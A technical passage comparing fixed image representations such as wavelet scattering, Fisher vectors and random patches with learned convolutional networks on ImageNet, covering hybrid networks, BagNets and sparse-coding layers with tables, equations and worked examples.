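Besides Fisher vectors and scattering, two simpler fixed representations are useful for comparison. One is a convolutional network whose weights keep their random starting values. Thiry, Belilovsky and colleagues (2021), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Patches in Deep Convolutional Kernels Methods*, built the other without labels, from 2,048 small patches cut at random from the training images. They first *whiten* the patches, or rescale them so that they vary about equally in every direction. For each patch of a new image, they then record which stored patches are closest, and they average these records over regions of the image.

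The learned networks in the table are AlexNet and ResNet-18, a newer network with 18 layers. AlexNet's convolutional layers feed an MLP with two hidden layers of 4,096 units each, while ResNet-18 ends in a linear classifier.

| Representation | Classifier | Top-1 (%) | Top-5 (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network with random weights | linear | 18.9 | – | Thiry and colleagues |
| Scattering, 1,539 channels | linear | 26.1 | 44.7 | Zarka and colleagues, 2019 |
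| Scattering, 1,251 channels | linear | 27.0 | 45.9 | Zarka and colleagues, 2020 |
| Patches, 128×128 images | linear | 35.9 | 57.4 | Thiry and colleagues |
| Patches, 64×64 images | one hidden layer | 39.4 | 62.1 | Thiry and colleagues |
| Scattering, 1,539 channels | MLP | 42.0 | 65.3 | Zarka and colleagues, 2019 |
| Fisher vectors | linear | 54.3 | 74.3 | *Scattering Networks for Hybrid Representation Learning* |
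| Fisher vectors | MLP | 55.6 | 78.4 | Zarka and colleagues, 2019 |
| AlexNet (learned) | MLP | 56.5 | 79.1 | Zarka and colleagues, 2019 |
| ResNet-18 (learned) | linear | 69.8 | 89.1 | Zarka and colleagues, 2020 |

Replacing the linear classifier with an MLP adds 15.9 points of top-1 accuracy to scattering but only 1.3 to Fisher vectors. Fisher vectors probably gain less because they already assign each descriptor to clusters before pooling, which is a non-linear step like the one a hidden layer adds.

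The fairest comparisons are between systems with the same type of classifier. With an MLP classifier, AlexNet's learned layers are 14.5 points ahead of scattering and 0.9 ahead of Fisher vectors. With a linear classifier, ResNet-18 is 42.8 points ahead of scattering and 15.5 ahead of Fisher vectors.

With an MLP, Fisher vectors score 13.6 points higher than scattering, a lead nearly as large as AlexNet's over scattering. So a large part of the gap measured with scattering is specific to scattering, not common to fixed features in general. At least two differences could explain this. Fisher vectors pool about 20,000 overlapping descriptors per image, according to *Scattering Networks for Hybrid Representation Learning*, while scattering describes only 14×14 = 196 neighbourhoods. Fisher vectors also use clusters fitted to real photographs, while no part of scattering is fitted to data.

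The results for patches make the second reason more plausible. The patches also come from real photographs, and with a linear classifier they beat scattering by about 9 points, even on smaller images. When Thiry and colleagues replaced the stored patches with random noise on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 86.7% to 78.6%. Fitting a representation to unlabelled images therefore adds several points of accuracy, and if we compare scattering with a trained network, we attribute those points to learning from labels.

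### The 2012 result with a stronger classifier

AlexNet won the 2012 competition by nearly 10 points of top-5 accuracy. But Perronnin and Larlus later came within 1 point of a single AlexNet by putting fully connected layers on top of Fisher vectors. Much of AlexNet's advantage over the older methods may therefore have come from its multilayer classifier and how it was trained, and less from its convolutional filters.

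This comparison has some weaknesses. Zarka and colleagues list the same MLP for both systems, but *Scattering Networks for Hybrid Representation Learning* describes four fully connected layers on the Fisher vectors, and AlexNet has three. The single-crop Fisher figure comes from a private communication. The system with 55.6% is also a hybrid, because its hidden layers are learned. The best result in the table for Fisher vectors without a learned hidden layer is 54.3%.

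That figure comes from a 2011 paper, so it predates the 2012 image set, although Thiry and colleagues consider accuracies on the 2010 and 2012 sets comparable. Zarka and colleagues also note that it involved averaging several models.

### The gap on other image sets

Zarka and colleagues give these accuracies for scattering with a linear classifier and for learned networks.

| Image set | Scattering, linear (%) | Learned network (%) | Difference |
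|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.2 | 98.7 (two layers) | −0.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 72.3 | 91.2 (ResNet-20) | 18.9 |
| ImageNet, top-1 | 27.0 | 69.8 (ResNet-18) | 42.8 |

The gap in percentage points more than doubles from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet. But scattering makes 3.1 times as many errors as the learned network on CIFAR-10 and only 2.4 times as many on ImageNet. If we count top-5 errors instead, the ratio on ImageNet is 5.0. It is safer to conclude that scattering is far behind on both datasets than to infer a precise trend from the three rows.

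A better fixed representation narrows the gap on CIFAR-10. In *Deep Roto-Translation Scattering for Object Classification*, Oyallon and Mallat (2014) added wavelets that filter across neighbouring angles as well as positions. Ordinary scattering treats each first-order angle separately, so it does not directly measure how the response changes as the wavelet turns. Oyallon and Mallat also used labels to select the most useful coefficients, and classified with a Gaussian support vector machine, a non-linear classifier based on distances between images.

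| Image set | Training images per class | Roto-translation scattering (%) | Supervised network (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 82.3 | 91.8 | 9.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 500 | 56.8 | 65.4 | 8.6 |
| Caltech-101 | 30 | 79.9 | 91.4 | 11.5 |
| Caltech-256 | 30 | 43.6 | 70.6 | 27.0 |

The gap is slightly smaller on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, even though CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes. Oyallon and Mallat attribute this to the smaller number of training images per class, which limits what a network can learn. The gap therefore depends on the amount of labelled data as well as on how complex the images are. ImageNet has both complex images and many labels. On the two Caltech sets, the supervised networks were pretrained on ImageNet, so the 27-point gap on Caltech-256 partly reflects over a million extra labelled photographs.

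### Comparing networks of the same depth

The scattering transform has two layers of wavelets, far fewer than the networks it competes with. To compare the two at equal depth, *Generic Deep Networks with Wavelet Scattering* (Oyallon, Mallat and Sifre, 2014) set scattering against published results for the first few layers of a network trained on ImageNet, with a linear classifier on top in each case.

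| Layers | Scattering, Caltech-101 (%) | Trained network, Caltech-101 (%) | Scattering, Caltech-256 (%) | Trained network, Caltech-256 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.2 | 44.8 | 19.3 | 24.6 |
| 2 | 68.8 | 66.2 | 34.6 | 39.6 |
| 3 | – | 72.3 | – | 46.0 |
| 7 | – | 85.5 | – | 72.6 |

On Caltech-101, wavelets performed slightly better than learned weights in the first two layers. On Caltech-256 they were about 5 points worse, but scattering used only grey images there. Most of the learned network's advantage came from its later layers. Adding depth without learning did not help, since a third layer of wavelets did not reduce scattering's errors.

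The first two layers of a seven-layer network may be at a disadvantage in this test, because they were trained to feed further layers, not a linear classifier. But shallow networks trained directly on ImageNet also do poorly. Thiry and colleagues cite top-5 accuracies of 26% for supervised networks with one hidden layer and 44% for those with two. Scattering with a linear classifier also reaches about 44%. On this evidence, learned weights are much better than wavelets only in networks with more than two layers.

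### How far learned networks have moved since ResNet-18

The best ImageNet models are now about 21 points ahead of ResNet-18. Codesota's *ImageNet-1k, still the deciding test*, a ranking updated in May 2026, lists a fine-tuned CoCa model first, with 91.0% top-1 accuracy. Top-1 accuracy has almost stopped improving. OpenCodePapers' *Image classification on ImageNet* lists a model with 90.2% in March 2020 and one with 90.94% in March 2022.

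Label errors are part of the reason. Peychev, Müller and colleagues write in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* that top-1 accuracy is no longer a sufficient measure of progress, and that the best models exceed 95% under newer labels and scoring rules.

These models are accurate even with a simple classifier. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) reports 89.3% for *linear probing*, which freezes a trained network and fits only a linear classifier to its output. Scattering gets 26–27% with the same type of classifier, so the gap is over 60 points.

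But the frozen network had also trained on very large image collections besides ImageNet, and the models near the top of the rankings are huge: the one with 90.94% has 1.8 billion weights, compared with ResNet-18's 11.7 million. The 60-point gap therefore partly reflects more data and larger models. AlexNet and ResNet-18 are better reference points for finding out which part of learning matters, because they learned from the same 1.28 million images as the classifiers on fixed representations.

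### Other differences between the systems

A network's total number of weights is a poor guide to its accuracy. In the figures that *Scattering Networks for Hybrid Representation Learning* collects, ResNet-18 beats AlexNet by 12 points with a fifth of the weights, and VGG-16 is no better than ResNet-18 despite having 138 million weights. Only about 2.5 million of AlexNet's 61 million weights are in its convolutional layers, and the rest, about 96%, are in its MLP.

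A linear classifier that uses all 301,644 scattering coefficients to separate 1,000 classes needs 302 million weights, five times AlexNet's total. ResNet-18 gives its classifier only 512 numbers per image. More coefficients give a linear classifier more ways to separate the classes, but also more ways to overfit the training set. On Caltech-101, scattering produces about 94,000 coefficients per image, and there are only about 3,000 training images. Using labels to select coefficients raised accuracy there by 5.4 points, compared with less than 1 point on CIFAR-10.

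Averaging the predictions of several models, or of one model on several crops of an image, cancels some of their individual errors. Competition results often include this averaging. AlexNet's top-5 accuracy was 83.6% in the competition, but public versions get 79.1% or 80.1%. Comparing a competition result with a single model on a single crop can therefore make the gap look several points larger or smaller than it is.

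**Data augmentation and training recipe.** *Data augmentation* means training on randomly cropped, shifted or mirrored copies of the images. Without it, the patch representation did about 2 points worse on CIFAR-10. Oyallon and Mallat's comparison excludes unsupervised results that used augmentation, but includes supervised networks that may have used it. Other training choices matter even more. Codesota lists ResNet-50 at 76.15%, and at 80.40% with a newer training recipe, a difference of over 4 points.

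Thiry and colleagues shrank the images to save computation. With a linear classifier, increasing the size from 64×64 to 128×128 pixels raised top-1 accuracy from 33.2% to 35.9%. The standard size is 224×224, so their result probably understates the accuracy patches can reach.

None of these differences is large enough to explain the 43-point gap between scattering and ResNet-18, but they could easily explain the 1-point gap between Fisher vectors and AlexNet, in either direction.

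### BagNets: learned descriptors without spatial arrangement

Fisher vectors discard most information about where things are in an image. A deep network can combine information from distant parts of the image, so it might recognise a bicycle by the position of its wheels relative to its frame. If that ability were the main source of the gap, a network without it should do about as well as Fisher vectors.

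Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built such a network. They started from ResNet-50 and replaced most of its 3×3 filters with 1×1 filters, so that each number in the last layer depends only on a small square patch of the image. The network, called a BagNet, computes a list of 2,048 features $f(p_i)$ for each patch $p_i$, averages the lists over all $P$ patches, and applies a linear classifier. The score of class $c$ is

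$$s_c = w_c\cdot\Big(\frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P} f(p_i)\Big)=\frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P} w_c\cdot f(p_i),$$

leaving out a constant. The right side shows that each patch contributes its own evidence for the class, whatever the other patches contain. Rearranging the list of patches does not change the sum. In Brendel and Bethge's example, five unconnected wheels would give a BagNet more evidence for "bike" than a normal photograph of a bicycle.

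| Patch size in pixels | Share of a 224×224 image | Top-5 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 9×9 | 0.2% | 70.0 |
| 17×17 | 0.6% | 80.5 |
| 33×33 | 2.2% | 87.6 |

With 17×17 patches, a BagNet matches AlexNet. With 33×33 patches, it scores 1.5 points below ResNet-18 and 6.5 below the much deeper ResNet-152, which gets 94.1%. Fisher vectors with a linear classifier get 74.3%, even though they receive some information about position and BagNets receive none. The BagNets' advantage must therefore come from better descriptions of the patches. Learning the local descriptor accounts for 13.3 of the 19.8 points between Fisher vectors and ResNet-152, or about two thirds.

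A BagNet seems to learn from the labels which patches are evidence for a class. For example, it often identifies the tench, a large fish, by fingers in front of a greenish background, because people tend to hold the fish up for the camera. A fixed descriptor also records the fingers, but it does not mark them as more informative than the rest of the picture.

Arrangement within a patch still matters. Enlarging BagNet's patches from 9×9 to 33×33 pixels adds 17.6 points, and the network that describes each patch is about 50 layers deep. Thiry and colleagues reach 62.1% with fixed patches and one hidden layer, 18 points below the BagNet with 17×17 patches. They call their result competitive with the smallest BagNet's 70.0%, but the 17×17 BagNet is a closer match because their 6×6 patches come from 64×64 images, so each covers as much of the scene as a 21×21 patch at standard resolution.

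BagNets show that a network can do well without using the large-scale arrangement of image parts, but ordinary networks might still rely on it. Brendel and Bethge tested this by giving VGG-16 images with the local textures kept and the overall shapes scrambled. Its accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people find such images much harder to recognise. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) cites a similar result, in which a linear classifier trained on a network's texture statistics did almost as well as the whole network. These statistics record which channels respond together, but not where.

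Brendel and Bethge also covered parts of an image, first one at a time and then all together. If a network adds up independent evidence from each part, the separate changes in its class score should sum to the combined change. This was nearly true of VGG-16 for parts more than 30 pixels apart. The sum matched the combined change less closely in deeper and more accurate networks, so the large-scale arrangement of parts may account for some of the remaining 6.5 points between the best BagNet and ResNet-152.

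## Learning a few layers on top of fixed wavelets

Wavelets do about as well as learned weights in the first two layers of a network, and most of the advantage of learned networks comes from later layers. An obvious experiment is to train a *hybrid network*, which uses the scattering transform as a fixed first stage and learns every layer after it. If it matches a network trained from the pixels up, learning the early layers was unnecessary.

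### Three learned layers at each position

Oyallon, Belilovsky and Zagoruyko (2017), in *Scaling the Scattering Transform*, built a simple hybrid for ImageNet. Scattering with $J=4$ turns each image into a 14×14 grid with 1,251 channels. Three learned 1×1 convolutions, which they call a *shared local encoder*, then transform the channel values at each position, using the same weights everywhere. Each convolution has 1,024 output channels. An MLP then combines the positions and assigns the class.

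Each output of the encoder describes a neighbourhood about 16 pixels wide, because 1×1 convolutions never combine positions. Applied to raw grey pixels, such an encoder could only distinguish them by brightness. All its information about edges and textures comes from the wavelets, and training determines only how to combine the channels.

This network reached 57.0% top-1 and 79.6% top-5 accuracy, compared with 56.9% and 80.1% for a public version of AlexNet. Scattering followed directly by an MLP reached 42.0% and 65.3%, so the three layers add about 15 points of top-1 accuracy. The figure is approximate because the two MLPs differ in size.

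Weight sharing is a likely reason the encoder helps so much. An MLP can also combine channels, but it has separate weights for each position, so it has to learn what fur looks like in the top left corner and again in the centre. The encoder learns this once, using 196 neighbourhoods from every training image.

AlexNet combines distant parts of the image much earlier: a number in its second layer depends on a region 32 pixels wide. Since the hybrid does equally well, Oyallon and colleagues conclude that a network can reach AlexNet's accuracy using context from the rest of the image only in its very last layers. The BagNet with 17×17 patches also matches AlexNet, which supports this conclusion, although it needed many more learned layers to describe each patch.

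Oyallon and colleagues also applied the ImageNet-trained encoder to the photographs of Caltech-101 and fitted a separate linear classifier to the output of each layer.

| Input to the linear classifier | Accuracy on Caltech-101 (%) |
|---|---|
| Scattering | 62.8 |
| First learned layer | 76.5 |
| Second learned layer | 80.1 |
| Third learned layer | 82.9 |

The first layer alone provides about two thirds of the improvement. What it learned on ImageNet also transfers to another set of photographs, so it can't all be specific to ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

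### Rotation in the first learned layer

The first learned layer is easier to interpret than a layer of an ordinary network, because each of its inputs has a known scale and angle. If the image turns by one step of the wavelets' angle grid, each first-order coefficient moves to the next angle, and its position turns with the image. For example, if there are four angles and an edge gives the coefficients 5, 1, 0, 1, they become 1, 5, 1, 0 after the turn. Whether the learned layer responds to the rotation depends on how its weights vary with the angle.

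| Weights on the four angles | Output before turning | Output after turning |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 7 | 7 |
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | 3 | −3 |

Equal weights make the output invariant to rotation, while alternating weights make it very sensitive to rotation. A Fourier transform of the weights along the angle separates the two cases, because equal weights have frequency zero and alternating weights have the highest possible frequency.

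Oyallon and colleagues computed this transform for the trained layer and found that most of the squared weight was at low frequencies. They conclude that the layer builds invariance to local rotations. When they set the smallest 80% of the Fourier weights to zero without retraining, top-1 and top-5 accuracy each fell by only 2 points.

The evidence for rotation invariance is suggestive but indirect. Wavelets at neighbouring angles overlap, so their coefficients tend to be correlated. Gradient descent changes a channel's weights by adding multiples of its inputs, so inputs that vary smoothly across angles would make the weights somewhat smooth too, whatever the labels were. The pruning result is also weak evidence that angular frequencies matter, because removing the smallest weights from ordinary layers often does little harm too. A direct test of invariance would rotate the images and measure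 how much the layer's output changes.

Even if the interpretation is right, it covers only one of the three layers. Roto-translation scattering also builds rotation into a fixed representation, and it was still about 9 points behind supervised networks on CIFAR-10. Rotation invariance is therefore unlikely to be the main thing the encoder learns.

### Replacing the early layers of a ResNet

A more powerful network on top of scattering gives much better results. Oyallon and colleagues used $J=3$, which keeps a finer grid of 28×28 positions with 651 channels, and added a 10-layer ResNet. This hybrid has only two groups of layers, compared with four in ResNet-18. Its learned layers include 3×3 spatial filters, so unlike the encoder, it can combine neighbouring positions at every step.

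The hybrid's top-5 error was 11.4%, against about 11.2% for a ResNet-18 trained with the same settings. *Compressing the Input for CNNs with the First-Order Scattering Transform* (Oyallon, Belilovsky and colleagues, 2018) then left out the second-order coefficients. This reduced the input to 75 channels, or 58,800 numbers per image, about 39% of the number of pixel values, and made the transform fast enough to use with larger networks.

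| Network | Top-1 (%) | Top-5 (%) | Weights (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattering, both orders, + 10-layer ResNet | 68.7 | 88.6 | 12.8 |
| Scattering, first order, + 10-layer ResNet | 67.7 | 87.7 | 11.4 |
| ResNet-18 | 68.9 | 88.8 | 11.7 |
| Scattering, first order, + 50-layer ResNet | 74.5 | 92.0 | 27.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 92.9 | 25.6 |
| Scattering, first order, + wide 50-layer ResNet | 76.2 | 92.8 | 107.2 |
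| Wide ResNet-50 | 77.9 | 94.0 | 68.9 |

Fixing the early layers lowers top-1 accuracy by 0.2 points in the smallest network and by 1.6 to 1.7 points in the larger ones. The missing second-order coefficients may account for part of the larger drops, since leaving them out lowered accuracy by 1 point in the 10-layer network. All of these drops are small compared with the 43-point gap between ResNet-18 and scattering with a linear classifier.

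Comparing 10 layers with 18 overstates the saving in depth, because the scattering stage is itself a small network, which Oyallon and colleagues count as three layers deep when $J=3$. The hybrid's first learned layers are also wider than the ones they replace, with 256 channels instead of 64 or 128. The replaced part of ResNet-18 contains only about 6% of its weights, so most of the weights are still learned.

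*Scattering Networks for Hybrid Representation Learning*, the extended version of the 2017 paper, also tests the reverse replacement. It takes a hybrid that gets 91.4% on CIFAR-10, freezes the learned upper layers, and trains a five-layer convolutional network to replace the wavelets. The new layers were trained for classification, so they could have learned something better than scattering, but accuracy was about 1 point lower. The wavelets had an advantage because the frozen upper layers had adapted to them, but the result is consistent with there being little left to gain in the early layers.

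Wavelets can also be combined with early layers that learn without labels. In *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy*, Passi, Robinson and Bonner (2026) fitted the channel mixing of an 11-layer wavelet network to unlabelled photographs. They could then freeze the first five layers and train the rest on miniImageNet, a small subset of ImageNet, losing little accuracy. Accuracy dropped sharply when the five frozen layers used random channel mixing instead.

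### Hybrids with few training images

A fixed first stage should help most when training images are scarce, since the network doesn't have to learn that small shifts leave the class unchanged. Oyallon and colleagues tested this on subsets of CIFAR-10 by comparing a wide ResNet trained from pixels with a similar network on top of scattering.

| Training images | Wide ResNet (%) | Scattering + wide ResNet (%) |
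|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34.7 | 38.9 |
| 500 | 46.5 | 54.7 |
| 1,000 | 60.0 | 62.0 |
| 50,000 | 95.7 | 93.1 |

The hybrid led by 8 points with 500 images but trailed by 2.6 points with the full training set. On STL-10, which has larger photographs in ten classes, the hybrid got 76.0% from 1,000 labelled images. Among the cited results, the best purely supervised network reached 70.1%, and the best method that also used STL-10's 100,000 unlabelled images reached 75.4%.

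A later benchmark casts doubt on the hybrid's advantage. *Image Classification with Small Datasets* (2022) repeated the comparison with 500 images from CIFAR-10, using a test set without near-copies of training images. It tuned the learning rate, batch size and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) separately for each method. The hybrid got 53.8%, close to its original result, but the wide ResNet got 55.2%, up from 46.5% in the 2017 comparison. With default settings, the ResNet again got 46.5%.

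So the 8-point lead came mostly from poor settings for the baseline. The default settings suit large training sets, and the best weight decay for 500 images was about 50 times higher than the default. Across five small image sets, including birds, skin lesions and medieval handwriting, the tuned ordinary networks averaged 70.2% and the hybrids 64.8%. The benchmark did not repeat the CIFAR-10 test with 100 images, where built-in knowledge should matter most.

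Minskiy and Bober (2022), in *Efficient Hybrid Network*, argue against stacking learned layers on top of scattering coefficients, because a network that receives only the coefficients cannot recover what they leave out. They instead fed first-order coefficients into an ordinary network at two early points, alongside its own learned features. Trained from scratch on all of Caltech-256, this network reached a mean average precision of 60.2%, compared with 54.2% for the same network without the coefficients. It also did better on the other three image tasks they tried.

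The additions include new learned layers as well as wavelets, so Minskiy and Bober disabled each input in turn. Removing the scattering coefficients lowered accuracy by 5.1 points on average, and removing the learned features at the same places lowered it by 1.5. But the largest of these training sets has about 24,000 images, so the experiments do not show whether wavelets would still help with ImageNet's 1.28 million.

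Stacked hybrids are still used when designers want to give the network a simpler input. *Beyond classification* (2026), for example, tests one on estimating the physical properties of astronomical mergers.

### Replacing the encoder with a sparse code

The shared encoder reaches AlexNet's accuracy with three learned layers, but this result doesn't show what those layers compute. Zarka and colleagues replaced them with a mathematically defined operation, computing a *sparse code*. A sparse code describes a vector $\beta$ as a combination of a few *atoms* from a dictionary. The atoms are the unit-length columns of a matrix $D$, and the code $\alpha$ lists how much of each atom to use, so that $D\alpha$ approximates $\beta$.

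Finding the smallest possible set of atoms is computationally very hard. The usual substitute is to penalise the sum of the coefficients instead of counting the non-zero ones:

$$\alpha^1=\arg\min_{\alpha\ge0}\;\tfrac12\|D\alpha-\beta\|^2+\lambda_*\sum_m\alpha(m).$$

The first term measures how badly the combination approximates $\beta$. The second adds $\lambda_*$ for every unit of coefficient, so using an atom lowers the total only if it improves the approximation enough. Increasing $\lambda_*$ gives a sparser code and a cruder approximation. Zarka and colleagues also require the coefficients to be nonnegative, so each atom is either present to some degree or absent.

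With a single atom $d$ of length one, the solution is $\max(d^T\beta-\lambda_*,0)$, which is a ReLU applied to $d^T\beta-\lambda_*$. This operation, called positive *soft-thresholding*, sets matches below $\lambda_*$ to zero and shrinks stronger ones by $\lambda_*$. A network layer with ReLUs can therefore carry out one step of a sparse coding algorithm.

In the full network, a learned 3×3 convolution $L$ first reduces the 1,539 scattering channels to 256. The vector $\beta$ holds these 256 values at one position. All 196 positions share a dictionary of 2,048 atoms. After the sparse coding step, the network averages the codes over 5×5 neighbourhoods and passes them to an MLP like AlexNet's.

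Sparse coding was used earlier for compression and noise removal, where a good dictionary reproduces the signal accurately. Here, gradient descent optimizes $D$, $L$, $\lambda_*$ and the classifier together to reduce classification errors, so training does not favor atoms that help to reproduce the image but not to distinguish the classes.

### The thresholding iteration

When atoms overlap, one ReLU step isn't enough, because a single pattern in $\beta$ produces a response from every atom that resembles it. The network therefore starts from $\alpha_0=0$ and repeats

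$$\alpha_n=\rho\big(\alpha_{n-1}+D^T(\beta-D\alpha_{n-1})-\lambda_n\big),\qquad
\lambda_n=\lambda_{\max}\Big(\frac{\lambda_{\max}}{\lambda_*}\Big)^{-n/N}.$$

The remainder $\beta-D\alpha_{n-1}$ is the part of $\beta$ that the current code does not reconstruct. Multiplying it by $D^T$ measures how well each atom matches this remainder. The algorithm adds the matches to the code, subtracts the threshold $\lambda_n$, and sets negative values to zero. The threshold decreases by the same factor at each step, until it reaches $\lambda_*$ after $N$ steps. Early on, only the strongest matches exceed the threshold. By the time it is low enough for weaker matches, the strong atoms already account for most of the signal that produced them.

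An example with two atoms shows the effect. Let $d_1=(1,0)$ and $d_2=(\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$, which are 60° apart and have an inner product of ½. Let $\beta=(4,0)$, which is exactly four times $d_1$. The second atom plays no part in $\beta$, but it matches it with strength 2. The update is

$$\alpha(1)\leftarrow\rho\big(4-\tfrac12\alpha(2)-\lambda_n\big),\qquad \alpha(2)\leftarrow\rho\big(2-\tfrac12\alpha(1)-\lambda_n\big).$$

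With $\lambda_{\max}=4$, $\lambda_*=0.5$ and three steps, the thresholds are 2, 1 and 0.5.

| Step | Code with thresholds 2, 1, 0.5 | Code with the threshold fixed at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | (3.5, 1.5) |
| 2 | (3, 0) | (2.75, 0) |
| 3 | (3.5, 0) | (3.5, 0.125) |
| 4 | – | (3.44, 0) |
| 5 | – | (3.5, 0) |

The decreasing thresholds never activate the wrong atom and reach the solution in three steps. A fixed threshold switches the wrong atom on, off and on again, and takes five steps to reach the same solution.

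Zarka and colleagues use 12 steps, each of which is a network layer. All 12 layers share the matrix $D$, so the sparse coding stage has only 256×2,048 = 524,288 learned weights besides the threshold.

### Accuracy with one learned dictionary

Adding the sparse code to scattering raised accuracy with both types of classifier.

| Input to the classifier | Classifier | Top-1 (%) | Top-5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
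| Scattering | linear | 26.1 | 44.7 |
| Sparse code $\alpha$ | linear | 51.6 | 73.7 |
| Scattering | MLP | 42.0 | 65.3 |
| Scattering + shared encoder | MLP | 57.0 | 79.6 |
| Approximation $D\alpha$ | MLP | 56.9 | 79.3 |
| Sparse code $\alpha$ | MLP | 59.2 | 81.0 |
| AlexNet's convolutional layers | MLP | 56.5 | 79.1 |

With the MLP, top-1 accuracy rose by 17.2 points, to 2.7 points above AlexNet. With a linear classifier, it rose by 25.5 points, but the exact gain is uncertain because the accuracy of a linear classifier on scattering depends heavily on how it is trained. *Scattering Networks for Hybrid Representation Learning* reports only 17.4% accuracy for such a classifier.

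Most of the improvement comes from the dictionary stage and little from the convolution $L$, even though $L$ has 3.5 million weights. Accuracy fell by less than 2 points when Zarka and colleagues removed $L$ or replaced it with a PCA fitted without labels, but by almost 16 points when they removed the sparse code.

The PCA version has about half a million label-trained weights between the wavelets and the classifier, a fifth as many as in AlexNet's convolutional layers, but its accuracy is close to AlexNet's. However, the MLP has two hidden layers that also learn from labels, so the linear result is a better measure of what one dictionary achieves by itself. That result is 51.6%, below the 54.3% of Fisher vectors with a linear classifier.

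### Does the network work by removing clutter?

Zarka and colleagues attribute the improvement to the removal of clutter. The threshold learned in training is high, so only about 4% of the coefficients are non-zero, or roughly 80 of the 2,048 atoms at each position. The approximation $D\alpha$ therefore misses about half of $\beta$. They interpret the remaining atoms as features that distinguish classes.

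"Half" refers to the length of the vector. Zarka and colleagues write that the approximation removes nearly half of the energy, but energy is the square of the length, so the discarded part has about a quarter of the energy. Some of the discarded part isn't clutter, because soft-thresholding also shrinks the atoms it keeps. In the two-atom example, $\beta$ contained no clutter, but the approximation was $3.5d_1$ instead of $4d_1$, an error of 12.5%.

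The gain in accuracy doesn't prove that removing something caused it. The transformation from $\beta$ to $D\alpha$ is non-linear and its weights are trained on labels, so it can make classes easier to separate in other ways. The shared encoder adds about as much accuracy as $D\alpha$ does, with three ordinary layers and no sparsity penalty. It has about 3.4 million weights, compared with 4 million in $L$ and $D$ together.

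Another experiment in the same paper is harder to reconcile with the explanation. In the iteration, $D^T$ measures how well each atom matches the remainder. Zarka and colleagues replaced it with a separate matrix $W^T$ and trained $W$ along with everything else:

$$\alpha_n=\rho\big(\alpha_{n-1}+W^T(\beta-D\alpha_{n-1})-\lambda_n\big).$$

Earlier work on sparse coding had introduced such a matrix to speed up convergence. Here it raised top-1 accuracy from 59.2% to 62.8% and top-5 accuracy from 81.0% to 83.7%, the best results in the paper. But the output no longer came close to minimising the sparse coding objective, so the network was no longer computing the sparse code that the theory describes.

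Accuracy rose without the sparse code, which suggests that the code itself is not the reason for the accuracy. The matrix $W$ adds another half a million weights, which may account for some of the gain. Zarka and colleagues reasonably kept $W=D$ for the rest of their analysis because they wanted a network they could understand. The constrained version retains 17.2 of the 20.8 points that the unconstrained one adds to scattering, so a sparse code is sufficient for most of the improvement but not necessary for it.

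With 8 steps instead of 12, the iteration approximated the sparse code less well, but classification accuracy hardly changed, which also suggests that sparsity matters little. Guth and colleagues later argued more directly against sparsity, using networks that threshold coefficients but keep their phase.

### The convergence theorem and the trained dictionary

The mathematical description also depends on whether 12 steps are enough to compute the sparse code. Zarka and colleagues prove that the error shrinks exponentially if

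$$s\,\mu<\tfrac12,\qquad \mu=\max_{m\ne m'}|D_m^TD_{m'}|.$$

Here $s$ is the number of atoms in the sparsest adequate code, and $\mu$, the *coherence*, is the largest overlap between two different atoms. If the condition holds and each step divides the threshold by a small enough factor $\gamma>1$, the error in any coefficient after $n$ steps is at most $2\lambda_{\max}\gamma^{-n}$. The proof works because the atoms in the code then cannot add up to a false match strong enough to pass the threshold.

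In the trained network, $s\mu$ is about 60, or 120 times the limit. Training could not have fixed this, because 2,048 atoms in 256 dimensions can't all be nearly perpendicular. The matrix of their inner products has rank at most 256 and trace 2,048, so its squared entries sum to at least 2,048²/256 = 16,384. The diagonal accounts for 2,048 of this. Spreading the rest evenly over the other entries gives each a size of about 0.058, so the largest is at least that size. The condition can therefore hold only for codes of at most eight atoms, and the network uses about 80.

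The theorem's condition is sufficient, but the iteration can converge without it. In the two-atom example, $s\mu$ is exactly ½, which violates the condition, yet three steps were enough. Zarka and colleagues measured the trained network's squared error relative to the true sparse code. After 12 steps it was 0.02, compared with 0.23 and 0.45 for two standard algorithms without decreasing thresholds. The evidence that the network computes an accurate sparse code with $W=D$ is therefore a measurement on one trained dictionary, not the theorem. With a separately trained $W$, the corresponding product is about 300, which violates the condition, and the iteration does fail to converge.

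### What AlexNet-level accuracy leaves out

With either the shared encoder or the sparse code, a modest amount of supervised learning on top of fixed wavelets reaches AlexNet's accuracy. But AlexNet is a weak baseline. ResNet-18 has a top-1 accuracy of 68.9%, which is 9.7 points above the sparse code with the MLP and 6.1 points above the version with a free $W$.

The 10-layer hybrid closes this gap, so fixed wavelets in the early layers don't prevent a network from reaching ResNet-18's accuracy. Compared with the shared encoder, it has more learned layers, a finer grid of positions, and learned spatial filters, any of which could explain its higher accuracy. Learned spatial filters may not be essential, since Zarka and colleagues later reached ResNet-18's accuracy with fixed wavelets throughout by learning the channel mixing at every scale.

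## Learning how channels are combined at every scale

Hybrid networks learn only the layers that come after the last wavelet filter. In *Separation and Concentration in Deep Networks*, Zarka and colleagues instead learn a channel-mixing matrix after each scale, and put only a linear classifier on top.

The design follows from the two ways of raising the Fisher ratio. *Separation* moves the class means apart, and *concentration* shrinks the variation within each class. Both use a *tight frame* $F$, a matrix for which $F^TF$ is the identity, followed by a fixed non-linearity. Multiplying a vector by $F$ may increase its number of coordinates, but it preserves the vector's norm.

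### Separation with a rectifier

Two classes can have the same mean and differ only in spread. Suppose each image has two independent channel values, both normally distributed around zero. In class A their standard deviations are 3 and 1, and in class B they are 1 and 3. The Fisher ratio is zero, and the best linear classifier gets 38% of the images wrong, compared with 50% for guessing.

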